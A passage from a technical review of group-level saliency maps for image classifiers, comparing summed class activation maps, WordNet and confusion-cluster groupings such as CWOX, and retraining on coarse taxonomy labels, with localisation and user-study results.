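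The rule makes each group as wide as a common structure allows. It produced 120 groups with at least two classes, including groups of 52 birds, 36 reptiles and 10 cars, and many pairs, such as two pianos and two scarves. The other 330 classes had no suitable partners, so adding maps changes nothing for a third of ImageNet. Kim and colleagues consider the task fairly well-defined for humans, but their criterion is anatomical and doesn't take into account whether the network treats the classes as similar.

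### Finding the object with and without the sum

Kim and colleagues tested the combined maps on object localisation. For ImageNet and CUB, a program keeps the map's pixels above a threshold, draws a tight box around each connected region and compares the boxes with one drawn by hand. The score is the percentage of photographs with a good enough match, averaged over lenient, medium and strict standards of overlap. For OpenImages, which has outlines of the objects, the score measures how well the map separates the object's pixels from the rest. The figures below are averages over three network architectures. CALM refers to the version trained with EM.

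| | CUB | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, one class | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| CAM, combined | 63.4 | 60.6 | 60.0 |
| CALM, one class | 52.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| CALM, combined | 65.4 | 62.8 | 62.7 |

The OpenImages scores don't change because each class there is the only one in its group. On ImageNet, combining the maps raised CALM's score by only 0.3 points and lowered CAM's by 1.8. For CAM, the gain on birds roughly cancelled the loss on ImageNet, and the average across datasets went from 61.2 to about 61.3. That average is calculated from the columns of the paper's table, which don't match its printed mean of 60.1 for combined CAMs.

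CALM's gain of 12.9 points on CUB is by far the best result for the union view, but part of it reflects a very low starting point. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022), a fixed blob in the centre of every photograph scores 56.8 on CUB, more than CALM's maps of single species. The low score of these maps fits the assumption behind the method, since a map confined to a beak or a wing produces a box that is too small.

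There is a more serious problem with treating this result as evidence about group-level maps. The group on CUB consists of all 200 classes, and at each location the class probabilities add up to one. The sum of the maps is therefore

Σ_y p(y, z | x) = p(z | x)

which is just the output of the layer that locates the cue. This map is class-agnostic. It shows where the network finds useful evidence about the species, and it can't show why the network took the animal for a bird, because this network has no other kind of answer and p_G is always 1. On ImageNet, where the groups do have alternatives, the benefit nearly vanished.

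None of these scores measures faithfulness, since a map loses points for marking the background even if the network relies on it.

### Averaging over a whole taxonomy

Cole and colleagues later tried averaging on iNatLoc500, a set of photographs of 500 animal species arranged in a biological taxonomy. They trained a classifier on the species and averaged the CAMs of every species in the same genus, family and so on up to phylum. They used the same localisation score as Kim and colleagues, with one network architecture:

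| Maps averaged over | Score |
|---|---|
| Species (plain CAM) | 60.2 |
| Genus | 59.8 |
| Family | 58.6 |
| Order | 55.0 |
| Class | 48.8 |
| Phylum | 40.1 |

The drop at the genus level is too small to mean much, since retraining a plain CAM model can shift its score by a similar amount. The 500 species belong to 317 genera, so many photographs had no other maps to average. The decline above the genus level is large, and at the phylum level the averaged maps did worse than the fixed blob in the centre, which scored 42.8.

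Kim and colleagues would not have combined a whole phylum, because their rule excluded "chordate", whose members differ too much in structure. But the rule allowed "bird", a class in the biological taxonomy, and the decline on iNatLoc500 had begun at the narrower levels of family and order. So mixing different body plans may explain the worst results but probably not the whole trend.

Equal weighting is a more likely cause. The largest phylum contains more than 300 of the species, so the species in the photograph contributes less than a third of one percent of the average. Cole and colleagues don't state whether they normalised each map before averaging. If they did, the maps of improbable species were scaled up to full strength, as in the chihuahua example. If they didn't, the averaged map explains the average logit, in which improbable species still count as much as the correct one.

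Cancellation would also have been a problem with raw maps. A raw CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, so averaging the CAMs of several classes is the same as averaging the classes' weights. Ordinary training barely changes the average of the weights over all classes, so the average over a very wide group retains little of what the network has learned about any particular animal.

In an earlier experiment, Yang, Kim and colleagues (*Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, 2019) ranked all of a network's classes by their probability for each photograph. The map of the most probable class tended to mark parts of the object, while the map of the least probable class tended to mark the background. The researchers reason that a class can only get a very low score if its weights avoid or suppress the object's features. On ImageNet, an inverted map of the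 least probable class alone located objects slightly better than the map of the most probable class, with an error of 52.3% against 54.2%.

This suggests that maps of very improbable classes should be subtracted, whereas a plain average adds them. Yang and colleagues got their best result on ImageNet, an error of 49.8%, by subtracting the maps of the bottom ten classes from that of the top class. Their best formula on CUB gave positive weights to the maps of the more probable half of the 200 classes and negative weights to the rest, which reduced the error from 50.6% to 47.6%. The same formula worked less well on ImageNet (52.6%), because the second most probable class there may belong to a different object in the photograph, such as the hand holding the target. On CUB, all the probable classes are birds, so their maps are likely to mark the same animal.

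The positive half of the CUB formula supports the idea that related classes mark complementary parts. The evidence against adding the maps of improbable members is less direct, because Yang and colleagues ranked all the classes together. In a photograph of a husky, the least probable dog breed may still be far more probable than a teapot, and that breed's map doesn't necessarily mark the background.

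Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, also found, in a different setting, that averaging maps can improve coverage but that adding more maps eventually makes it worse. They trained separate networks to tell one class from each of 19 others, for example cats from bottles and cats from chairs, and averaged the resulting Grad-CAM maps of the cat. The overlap with the true outline was 0.40 for the best two or three maps and 0.35 for all 19, compared with 0.27 for a single network trained on all the classes. The 0.40 is optimistic because they picked the best maps using the true outlines, but even the average of all 19 beat the single network.

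The iNatLoc500 result is therefore evidence against giving every member's CAM the same weight. We can infer little from it about sums like CALM's, in which an improbable class contributes almost nothing. With an ordinary classifier, weighting each raw CAM by p(c|G), the class's share of the group's probability, would have a similar effect. The weighted sum is the gradient-based map of the group logit z_G, so adding maps this way is equivalent to combining scores.

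*When Labels Have Structure* (2026) adds up probabilities instead of class maps, giving each node of a hierarchy its own output plus the outputs of everything below it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) pools maps over many photographs of one class, such as 100 photographs of chihuahuas, to show what the network relies on for that class in general.

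*Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) observes that classifiers for different levels of a hierarchy may focus on different regions of the same photograph. Its method groups small image patches into larger ones so that the fine and coarse classifiers focus on corresponding regions. If separately trained classifiers differ in this way, even an exact sum of breed maps describes only how a breed classifier arrives at "dog", and a network trained on the label "dog" may rely on different regions.

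## Who decides which classes form the group: a human taxonomy or the model's confusions

Adding up scores and adding up maps both require a list of the classes in the group. The list can come from categories people already use, such as dogs, cars and musical instruments, or from grouping the classes that the classifier tends to confuse. Elisha and colleagues use WordNet, a human taxonomy, while Xie and colleagues use the classifier's confusions. For some photographs, such as one of a screwdriver, the two approaches give very different groups.

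### Groups from WordNet

The main argument for a taxonomy is that its groups match the questions people ask. Someone who wants to know why a network labeled an image "dog" doesn't know which breeds the network confuses. A group from WordNet usually has a familiar name, so the user can tell what the map is supposed to explain.

A WordNet group also stays the same for every model. Elisha and colleagues compare saliency methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers, a comparison that only makes sense if "car" covers the same classes for each model. WordNet groups are easy to obtain, too. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, from the documentation of robustness, a software package for training and testing classifiers, describes merging ImageNet classes along the WordNet hierarchy as a common workaround for researchers who don't want all 1,000 classes.

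Elisha and colleagues require at least five classes in every group. Their procedure for each class is:

1. If the class belongs to an existing WordNet group with at least five classes, assign it to that group.
2. If not, merge it with neighbouring groups until the result has at least five.
3. If a single broader category covers the merged group, use its name. Otherwise, join the names of the groups that went into it.

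Their group "car" has ten members: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance. It needed no merging, and most people would accept it as a list of cars.

Merging classes can change the question, however. ImageNet has only two piano classes, which Kim and colleagues kept as a pair when they grouped classes by body structure. A minimum of five classes per group would mean adding others to the pair, perhaps the organ, the accordion and something less similar. The question "why piano?" would then become "why keyboard instrument?" at best, and at worst the group's label would be a list of class names that no user would ask about.

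The map may hardly change. If it explains the group probability p_G, a class with almost no probability, such as accordion, has little influence on it. The map then still shows why the network predicted piano, but its name is misleading.

The rule also doesn't determine which level to use. A husky belongs to "dog", "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal", all of which have more than five members, so someone still has to choose among them.

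WordNet arranges words by meaning, and things with related meanings may look nothing alike. *BREEDS* criticises a set of 36 superclasses that Huh, Agrawal and Efros built from WordNet. One of them, "covering", includes both window shades and pyjamas. It also shares 49 ImageNet classes with another superclass, "commodity", so a question like "why covering and not commodity?" would have those classes on both sides. *BREEDS* modifies the hierarchy before using it.

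### WordNet categories inside the network

The case for WordNet would be stronger if flat classifiers learned something like its categories without being given them. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) looked for such categories in the hidden neurons of networks trained on ImageNet. They count each channel of a layer as one neuron, so a neuron has a value in every cell of the layer's grid. Their method has three steps.

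1. Take an image containing a concept, such as "mammal", and compute the gradient of the concept's score with respect to a hidden layer. Combine the channels into one value per cell and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Cells with a value of at least 0.5 form the concept's region, and the rest are background.
2. Collect these cells from many images and train a linear classifier, L_e, to separate the cells of concept e from the background and from the cells of other concepts. Its input r is the list of the neurons' values in one cell. Its output, σ(αᵀr), is a confidence between 0 and 1, where α holds the learned weights and σ is the logistic function.
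3. Score each neuron by how much the classifier depends on it.

The score of neuron d is based on the Shapley value:

φ = Σ_r | Σ_i (L_e^⟨S_i ∪ d⟩(r) − L_e^⟨S_i⟩(r)) | / (M · R)

Here i runs over M trials and r over all R cells. In each trial, a program picks a random set S_i of other neurons, keeps their values and randomises the rest. It trains the classifier once with neuron d intact and once with d randomised, and records the difference in confidence. A neuron that is useless alone but helpful in combination can therefore still score well. But the absolute value discards the sign, so a neuron whose activity counts against "mammal" can score as highly as one whose activity counts in favour.

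Neuron 445, one of 512 in a late convolutional layer of VGG-19, contributed more than any other neuron in that layer to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". The distinction between mammals and everything else developed gradually across layers. The mammal classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.04 at an early layer to 0.46 and 0.66 at later ones, and to about 0.8 at the layer with neuron 445. Some findings don't fit WordNet. Neuron 199 contributed to "car" as well as "mammal" and "bird", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

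To check the neuron scores, Wang and colleagues trained concept classifiers on only the highest-scoring neurons and used these classifiers to locate objects. A prediction counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by more than 50%. The figures below are HINT's best results for each network and the best results among the earlier methods they tested. The concept for ImageNet was "whole", a WordNet category that includes animals, people and plants, and the concept for CUB's bird photographs was "animal".

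| | HINT, ImageNet | Best earlier method | HINT, CUB | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 66.1% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 54.5% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| Inception v3 | 58.7% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 70.7% |

HINT's results on CUB are more impressive because the earlier methods were tuned on that dataset and HINT was not. In VGG16, a tenth of the neurons did about as well as four fifths, so a small share of the neurons holds most of the information the classifier needs. ResNet-50, however, did better with more neurons.

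These results show that hidden layers contain enough information to pick out some WordNet superclasses. They are weaker evidence that a group-level explanation should use those superclasses, because a linear classifier can find a pattern in a layer that the network never uses for its output. Locating a "whole" is also close to telling objects from background, which doesn't require much of a taxonomy.

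Wang and colleagues did not try the same procedure on arbitrary sets of classes or on classes the model confuses, so we don't know whether WordNet's categories give different results from other groupings. They acknowledge that HINT can't handle concepts outside the hierarchy. Step 1 also requires a score for "mammal", but a flat classifier has no such output, and the main text of the paper doesn't define one.

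### Groups from the model's confusions

The argument for grouping classes by the model's confusions is that an explanation of a model should use the distinctions the model makes. If a network gives two labels similar scores for an object, a human taxonomy won't record this, and an explanation that ignores it may omit something important about the network's behavior.

Groups from a human taxonomy often agree with groups based on the model's confusions. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) presents a tool that displays a network's confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each class receive each label. When the classes are ordered by a suitable hierarchy, similar classes form visible blocks in the table. The user can load an existing hierarchy or build one from the confusions.

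*CASE* also uses a confusion matrix, M, computed on images held out from training. To find the rivals of class u, it takes the k other classes v with the largest entries M[u, v]. Each class gets its own list, and the lists needn't be mutual, so malamute might be on husky's list without husky being on malamute's. The lists are suitable for contrasting one class with its rivals, but they don't divide the classes into groups.

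Xie and colleagues do divide the classes into groups, in a method called CWOX (contrastive whole-output explanation). They first considered grouping two classes when their saliency maps overlap, but found no overlap threshold that suited all cases. They turned to the classifier's outputs instead. If a classifier often gives two classes, such as rabbit and hare, high probabilities for the same image, it probably has trouble telling them apart.

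CWOX finds these classes in four steps, the first two of which happen only once for each classifier.

1. Run the classifier on a large set of images, typically its training set, and write down the top classes for each image. Treat each list as a short document whose words are class names.
2. Fit a hierarchical latent tree to the documents. At the bottom of the tree is a yes-or-no variable for each class, recording whether it appears in a document. Each hidden variable at level 1 accounts for several classes that tend to appear together. Those at level 2 account for level-1 patterns that tend to appear together, and so on.
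3. For the image to be explained, take the top K classes. K can be a fixed number, such as five, or however many classes it takes to exceed a total probability such as 95%.
4. Remove all other classes from the tree and cut it at level 1. The remaining classes that share a level-1 variable form a confusion cluster.

The fitting procedure searches for the tree structure with the best Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. In the tree for ResNet-50, one level-1 variable joins hare and wood rabbit, another joins violin and cello, and a third joins banjo, acoustic guitar and electric guitar. A level-2 variable joins violin and cello to the banjo and guitars.

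In a 2024 talk on the work of Xie and colleagues, Nevin Zhang justified the hidden variables by the common cause principle, which holds that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else influences both. "Cello" and "violin" appear together whenever a photograph contains an object that could be either, so the object is the common cause. "Cello" and "acoustic guitar" appear together only when both instruments are present, which should happen less often.

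### Two rounds of contrast

CWOX then makes maps in two stages, using an existing saliency method such as Grad-CAM or RISE to produce a base map H. For a cluster, the target is its group logit or group probability. The first stage contrasts each cluster C_i with the other clusters:

Ĥ(C_i) = ReLU[H(C_i) − H(C∖C_i)]

where C∖C_i is the union of the other clusters. If there is only one cluster, the map is simply H(C_i). The second stage contrasts each class c with the rest of its own cluster:

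Ĥ(c) = supp(Ĥ(C_i)) × ReLU[H(c) − H(C_i∖c)]

The factor supp(Ĥ(C_i)) limits the class map to the region where the cluster map is positive. If c is the only class in its cluster, its base map replaces the difference, and a threshold ε defines the region.

Xie and colleagues' main example is a photograph with guitars on the left and a cello on the right. ResNet-50 gives it probabilities of 83.9% for cello, 8.1% for acoustic guitar, 3.6% for banjo, 2.1% for violin and 0.8% for electric guitar. The tree splits these classes into {cello, violin}, with a total probability of 86.0%, and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}, with 12.5%.

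To see how the equations work, suppose the base maps have the following values in three regions. The numbers are invented, but their pattern follows the published maps.

| | Cello's lower body | Cello's strings | Guitars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base map, cello and violin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Base map, guitars and banjo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Cluster map, cello and violin** | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0** |
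| Base map, cello | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Base map, violin | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Cello against violin** | **0.5** | **0** | **0** |
| **Violin against cello** | **0** | **0.2** | **0** |

The cello's base map exceeds the violin's by 0.2 in the region of the guitars. This difference doesn't appear in the final cello map because the cluster map is zero there.

In the published maps, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello over violin, and the middle section of the strings supports violin over cello. On the other side of the photograph, the lower body supports acoustic guitar, the bridge supports banjo and the strings support electric guitar.

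Xie and colleagues also tried a single stage, which contrasts each class with all the other top classes at once, but the resulting maps didn't make clear what distinguished the instruments. The reason may be that violin, the cello's closest competitor, has little influence on a combined map of the cello's four rivals. It has only 14% of the probability they share, so most of the contrast is with the guitars and banjo.

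The cluster map depends on what else the classifier detects in the photograph. Here it highlights the regions that lead the classifier to favor cello or violin over guitar or banjo.

The grouping also depends on the rule for choosing K. The example uses the top five classes, but Xie and colleagues use fewer in their experiments if fewer reach 95%. In this photograph, cello, acoustic guitar and banjo together reach 95.6%, so violin would drop out and cello would be the only class in its cluster.

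The two stages also differ in resolution. According to the supplement by Xie and colleagues, Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 for clusters and an earlier, finer layer for classes. A cluster map may therefore look broader than a class map partly because its grid has larger cells, and a reader comparing the two maps by eye can't separate this effect from that of the wider target.

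### Screwdrivers and syringes

Confusion clusters are most useful when the classifier confuses things that people would not group together. Given two photographs of screwdrivers, GoogleNet assigned 49% to screwdriver and 38% to syringe in the first, and 38% and 50% in the second. According to Xie and colleagues, the two classes are far apart in WordNet but close in the latent tree. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical, but the contrastive maps highlighted the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe.

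A WordNet group such as "tool" would contain screwdriver but presumably not syringe, which would affect the group-level map. Suppose the object's long, thin shape adds 2 to the logits of both classes, the handle adds 1 to the screwdriver logit only, and neither affects any other class. We use the log-odds as the score, take the probabilities from the first photograph, and assume that screwdriver is the only plausible member of the "tool" group.

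| Group | Shape | Handle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (without syringe) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Screwdriver and syringe | 2 | 0.56 |

Syringe has about three quarters of the probability outside "tool", so the log-odds subtract three quarters of the evidence for syringe, including most of the effect of the shape. The map of "tool" therefore shows mainly what makes the object a screwdriver and not a syringe, although the user didn't ask about syringes. The map of the confusion cluster keeps the shape, which is why both labels came up, but there is no common word for "screwdriver or syringe", and few users would think to ask about it.

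The same problem can arise with more familiar objects. Elisha and colleagues' "car" group includes ambulance but not police van, while the latent tree for ResNet-50 puts the two together. If the network gives the two similar scores, a map of "car" will mostly show evidence against police van, such as the red cross on the ambulance's side.

### When the group is a scene

Confusion clusters can group objects that look nothing alike. The tree for ResNet-50 puts mouse and computer keyboard in one cluster because they appear together in photographs, and therefore in the classifier's top classes. The argument that labels for different objects coincide less often doesn't hold for objects that are usually on the same desk.

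Xie and colleagues suggest treating the pair as a composite object, "mouse + computer keyboard", for which the two labels compete. The cluster map then marks the whole arrangement, and the second-stage maps separate the mouse from the keyboard. This worked well in their example, whereas the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were very similar. Their supplement includes other composites, such as a desk with a desktop computer, a street sign with a traffic light, and a drumstick with a drum.

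A cluster map can show why the network recognized a kind of animal, as with hare and wood rabbit, or a kind of scene, as with mouse and keyboard. The latent tree doesn't distinguish these cases because its documents list only which classes appeared together. A user who assumes every cluster is a kind of object will misread some of the maps.

An example in the supplement shows a more serious consequence. The photograph's true label is "gown", but ResNet-50 gives 54% to hoopskirt, 22% to gown, 14% to groom and 9% to lakeside. Hoopskirt and gown are rival labels for the same garment, so they should share a cluster, but gown is clustered with groom, presumably because ImageNet contains many wedding photographs. The maps therefore contrast gown with groom, a distinction that needs little explanation. No map directly contrasts gown with hoopskirt, the class the network wrongly preferred. Here a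 taxonomy that grouped clothes together would have been more helpful.

*Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) identifies the same two sources of confusion, overlapping features and shared contexts, in classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. It proposes that explanations based on human-readable concepts can reveal which source is responsible. A similar method for CWOX's clusters would let users distinguish clusters of similar objects from clusters of objects that appear in the same scenes. Checking whether the class maps overlap isn't enough, because the maps for mouse and keyboard were similar too.

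### What the tests measured

Xie and colleagues tested CWOX on 10,000 randomly selected images from the ImageNet validation set. They wanted to know whether a map finds the evidence for a class c over its rivals C′, so they adapted the deletion test to track a contrastive score:

s = P(c) × (1 − P(C′))

If the map is good, deleting its most salient pixels lowers the probability of c and raises that of the rivals, so s falls quickly. The contrastive AUC adds up s over the pixels with at least half the map's maximum value and divides by the total number of pixels in the image. Lower values are better. When maps differ in their number of salient pixels, the comparison uses the smallest number for all of them.

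A companion measure, CDROP, takes the total fall in s after deleting all of a map's salient pixels and reduces it if those pixels cover more than 5% of the image. Higher values are better.

The contrastive AUC, in thousandths, was:

| Network and base method | Separate maps | One-stage contrast | CWOX, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 7.54 | 7.19 | 5.78 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 5.18 | 4.65 | 4.08 |
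| GoogleNet, Grad-CAM | 5.93 | 5.37 | 4.47 |
| GoogleNet, RISE | 3.36 | 3.12 | 2.78 |

For ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, CWOX scored 0.00578, 23% lower than the 0.00754 for separate maps. The one-stage contrast lowered the score by only 5%, so most of the improvement came with the second stage. The ranking was the same on CDROP, with 0.0821 for CWOX, 0.0701 for the one-stage contrast and 0.0684 for separate maps.

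The design of the test behind these figures somewhat favours CWOX. The rivals C′ are the other members of the class's confusion cluster, and the second-stage map subtracts exactly those classes. The test scores the one-stage map on a task other than the one it was built for. The finer layer in the second stage may also have helped CWOX, since the supplement lists separate settings for its two stages but none for the other methods.

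Elisha and colleagues object to both measures. They argue that the threshold for salient pixels assumes that most of a map is zero, which isn't true of the dense maps some methods produce. They also criticise multiplying the probabilities. In the cello photograph, P(violin) is only 2.1%, so s starts at almost exactly P(cello), and a map can lower it just by removing the cello, without making the violin any more likely. The ordinary cello map eventually lowered s more than the CWOX map did, but only after deleting about five times as many pixels.

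Neither measure tests the cluster maps, because both compare a class only with the other members of its cluster. Xie and colleagues also didn't run their two-stage method with WordNet groups in place of confusion clusters. The results support contrasting a class with its close competitors, but they don't show that a latent tree finds better groups than a taxonomy.

The user study has a similar limit. Its 120 participants were 60 postgraduates who had trained image classifiers and 60 first-year undergraduates who had not. Each participant saw maps from only one method, with RISE as the base. After a tutorial, they practised on examples of two easily confused classes, such as cello and violin, guessing which map belonged to which label and then seeing the right answer. In the evaluation, they matched maps to labels for new photographs without seeing the answers. Everyone completed two rounds,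 each with a different pair of classes.

| | Separate maps | One-stage contrast | CWOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, experts | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy, novices | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), experts | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), novices | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Random guessing between two labels would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so the separate maps were of no help at all for this task. CWOX helped both groups considerably. The one-stage contrast in the study was a variant based on an earlier method, SCOUT, which multiplies one map by the inverse of another. It had a worse contrastive AUC than the subtraction in the table above for both networks and both base methods, so a stronger alternative might have narrowed the gap. (One sentence in the paper ranks the two variants the other way round, contrary to its own tables.)

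Participants matched maps to classes within a pair, so the study did not test the group map itself. They were not asked what the map for {cello, violin} showed, or whether it explained why the network predicted that kind of instrument. The choice of pairs also favoured CWOX. Ten AI researchers chose them by nomination and vote from the level-1 clusters of the latent tree, after unfamiliar and ambiguous classes were removed. Xie and colleagues name six pairs in their supplement, including harvester and tractor, and basketball and volleyball. All six are pairs of similar objects, and none include scenes.

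### When the choice matters

The choice between a taxonomy and the model's confusions matters less if the map explains the group's probability or its log-odds, because improbable classes then have little weight. In a WordNet group of more than 100 dog breeds, only the few with substantial predicted probability affect the map much. If those are husky and malamute, the map for "dog" will be nearly the same as the map for a cluster containing only those two.

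The two approaches give different maps when a strong competitor for the same object is outside the WordNet group, as with the syringe and the police van. They also differ when a confusion cluster is too narrow for the question. Suppose a network gives similar scores to husky and beagle, but the latent tree puts them in different clusters. CWOX then subtracts the beagle's map from the husky's, which removes much of the shared evidence that would answer "why dog?". Cutting the tree at a higher level might put the breeds in one cluster, but the tree may have no node that corresponds to "dog".

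When a user asks about a named category, it therefore seems best to start with the taxonomy and check it against the model's confusions. If the most probable classes outside the group are labels for the same object, the map will mostly show what distinguishes the group from those classes. The user can then add them to the group or name them in the question, as in "why car and not police van?". For debugging a classifier, the confusion clusters are the better starting point because they can reveal groupings the user wouldn't have thought to ask about.

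## Training the classifier on the superclass itself

All the methods described so far derive "dog" from the outputs for separate breeds. One objection is that a flat classifier never predicts whether a photograph shows a dog. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (Ke, 2025) describes the usual practice for diatoms, a type of microscopic algae. The network predicts only the species, and a program then looks up its genus, family and order in the taxonomy. If this objection is right, a faithful map of a superclass requires a model with an output for that superclass. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of this kind. It compares an image with learned prototypes at every level of a taxonomy, so each level's prediction has its own explanation.

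The objection has some force, because a flat classifier's output can be read in two ways when deciding whether a photograph shows a dog. Suppose the classifier gives 30% for cat, 25% for husky, 25% for malamute and 20% for beagle. The top class is "cat", but the group probability of "dog" is 70%. A network with a single output for "dog" doesn't have this ambiguity.

But training a flat classifier on breeds also teaches it to tell dogs from other things, even though it has no separate output for "dog". The usual loss for a photograph of a husky is −log p_husky, which splits into a group part and a within-group part, just as the husky map does. Training on this loss therefore pushes up both the probability of the group and the husky's share of it.

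One can also reply to the objection that a map from a retrained model explains only that model. It doesn't show why the original network took an animal for a dog. This matters if the two networks rely on different features, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their labels and last layer. One network in each pair learned the coarse classes directly. The other learned fine classes, and they converted its predictions to coarse ones for the test.

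| Task | Trained on coarse labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| 20 groups (CIFAR-100) | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| 10 animal groups (CIFAR-100) | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| Dog or cat (ImageNet) | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable (ImageNet) | 89.65% | 93.15% |

In the test with dogs and cats, the network trained on five breeds of dog and five kinds of cat made 27% fewer mistakes than the one trained only on "dog" and "cat". Chen and colleagues think that fine labels lead a network to learn more features. If so, a network trained on "dog" may lack some of the features that a flat classifier uses to recognise dogs, and those features would be missing from its maps. This evidence is indirect, since networks that differ in accuracy can still have similar maps. Ke also reports that accuracy at the top level of the diatom taxonomy rose from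 96.2% to 99.5% as the network learned finer levels too, although the set of images also changed.

### Retraining at every level of a taxonomy

Cole and colleagues compared the maps themselves. They built the iNatLoc500 dataset for this purpose, with a hierarchy in which all the categories at one level are about equally specific. Each of its 500 species is six steps below "animal". The dataset has 138,000 training images with labels only and 25,000 images with a box around the animal. Five researchers checked about 65,000 candidates by hand to get these boxes and kept half.

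They replaced the species labels with genus names, trained a new classifier, and drew boxes from its CAMs. They then did the same for families, orders, classes and phyla. The scores below use the same measure as the earlier experiment with averaged maps. CutMix is a training method that pastes patches of one photograph into another.

| Training labels | Number of categories | CAM | CAM with CutMix |
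|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Family | 184 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Order | 61 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Class | 18 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Phylum | 5 | 60.3 | 61.1 |

Cole and colleagues report a largest gain of 5.1 points for plain CAM (the rounded scores in the table give 5.2). Three other training methods showed the same rise and fall, with gains of 3.9 to 5.4 points. These gains are much larger than chance variation. When Cole and colleagues retrained the CAM classifier five times at each level, the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.8 points. The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of method, since all five methods scored within 1.8 points of each other with species labels (58.9 to 60.7). Training on orders scored more than ten points higher than averaging the species maps over each order.

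Coarse labels also reduced the amount of data needed. A classifier trained on 50 images from each of the 184 families, 9,200 in all, located animals as well as one trained on all 138,000 images with species labels.

### Are the boxes from fine labels too small?

Kim and colleagues combined maps because they assumed that the map of a narrow class covers too little of the animal, which would make its predicted box too small. To test this, Cole and colleagues divided the area of each predicted box by the area of the true one. With species labels, the predicted boxes tended to be too large. As the labels became coarser, the boxes came closer to the true size, and the share of the map's activation inside the true box rose until it dropped sharply at the phylum level. On this dataset, then, the species maps erred mainly by extending into the background.

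The result is less decisive about where the strongest evidence lies. Each box surrounds the pixels above a threshold, and the analysis uses the threshold that gives the most boxes with at least 50% overlap. Suppose a map has a value of 1 on a bird's beak, 0.3 on its body and 0.2 on the branch under it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a box around the beak, while 0.1 gives a box around the bird and the branch. A map that peaks on a small part can therefore still produce an oversized box. The analysis also doesn't cover CUB, where Kim and colleagues got their large gain.

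At the phylum level, the maps broke up into many separate regions and located animals no better than the species maps, yet classification accuracy was highest. Cole and colleagues suggest that the network had begun to rely on properties of the whole scene, such as land or water. The high accuracy is less impressive because one phylum accounts for 68% of the training images, so a network could do fairly well by always predicting it.

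### Why a good box doesn't make a faithful map

If the network distinguishes phyla by land and water, a faithful map would highlight the background and score lower for it. The drop at the phylum level may therefore reflect a change in what the network uses rather than less faithful maps.

High scores aren't a reliable sign of faithfulness either. Cole and colleagues also trained a segmentation model directly on boxes, using 25 images per species. Its maps scored 78.6, well above every CAM at every level, but they don't explain any classification, because the model only learned to mark animals. The rise from 60.2 to 65.4 therefore doesn't show that the order maps are more faithful to their network than the species maps are to theirs.

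The scores do show that the two networks' maps differ in where they place the evidence in the same photographs. This fits the reply that retraining produces a different model, but the difference may come partly from the target, since one map explains a species and the other an order. Comparing the order network's map with a map of the order's group probability in the species network could separate the two effects. Deletion tests could then measure each map's faithfulness, with each test run on the network that the map explains.

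### Uneven hierarchies

Coarser labels also improved localisation by 4.4 points on the CUB dataset and 4.3 on FGVC-Aircraft, which sorts aircraft by variant, family and manufacturer. On CUB, the score didn't fall at the coarsest level. Cole and colleagues point out that CUB contains only birds, so even its coarsest categories are narrower than a phylum.

ImageNet did not benefit, which Cole and colleagues attribute to its WordNet hierarchy, where a category's number of steps from the root is a poor measure of how specific the category is. In *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, Park, Wang and Yu (2025) report that ImageNet's classes range in depth from 5 to 19 levels and that 30% of them, including minivan, have more than one path to the root.

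Such a tree has no natural equivalent of "order", so Cole and colleagues merged only the deepest classes at each step. After a few steps, the labels mix broad categories from deep branches with narrow ones from shallow branches. The negative result therefore applies to labels coarsened in this uneven way, and a network trained to separate "dog" from categories of similar breadth might do better.

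An uneven hierarchy also affects what a saliency map means. When Park, Wang and Yu arranged ImageNet's mammals by their depth in WordNet, "spaniel" and "English toy spaniel" ended up at the same level, although an English toy spaniel is a kind of spaniel. A network trained at that level must choose between them, so a map for "spaniel" partly explains why the network chose it over "English toy spaniel". In a test on this tree, a hierarchical classifier reached 63.5% accuracy on the 120 finest classes but 0% at a level with only three classes, where some photographs had no natural label.

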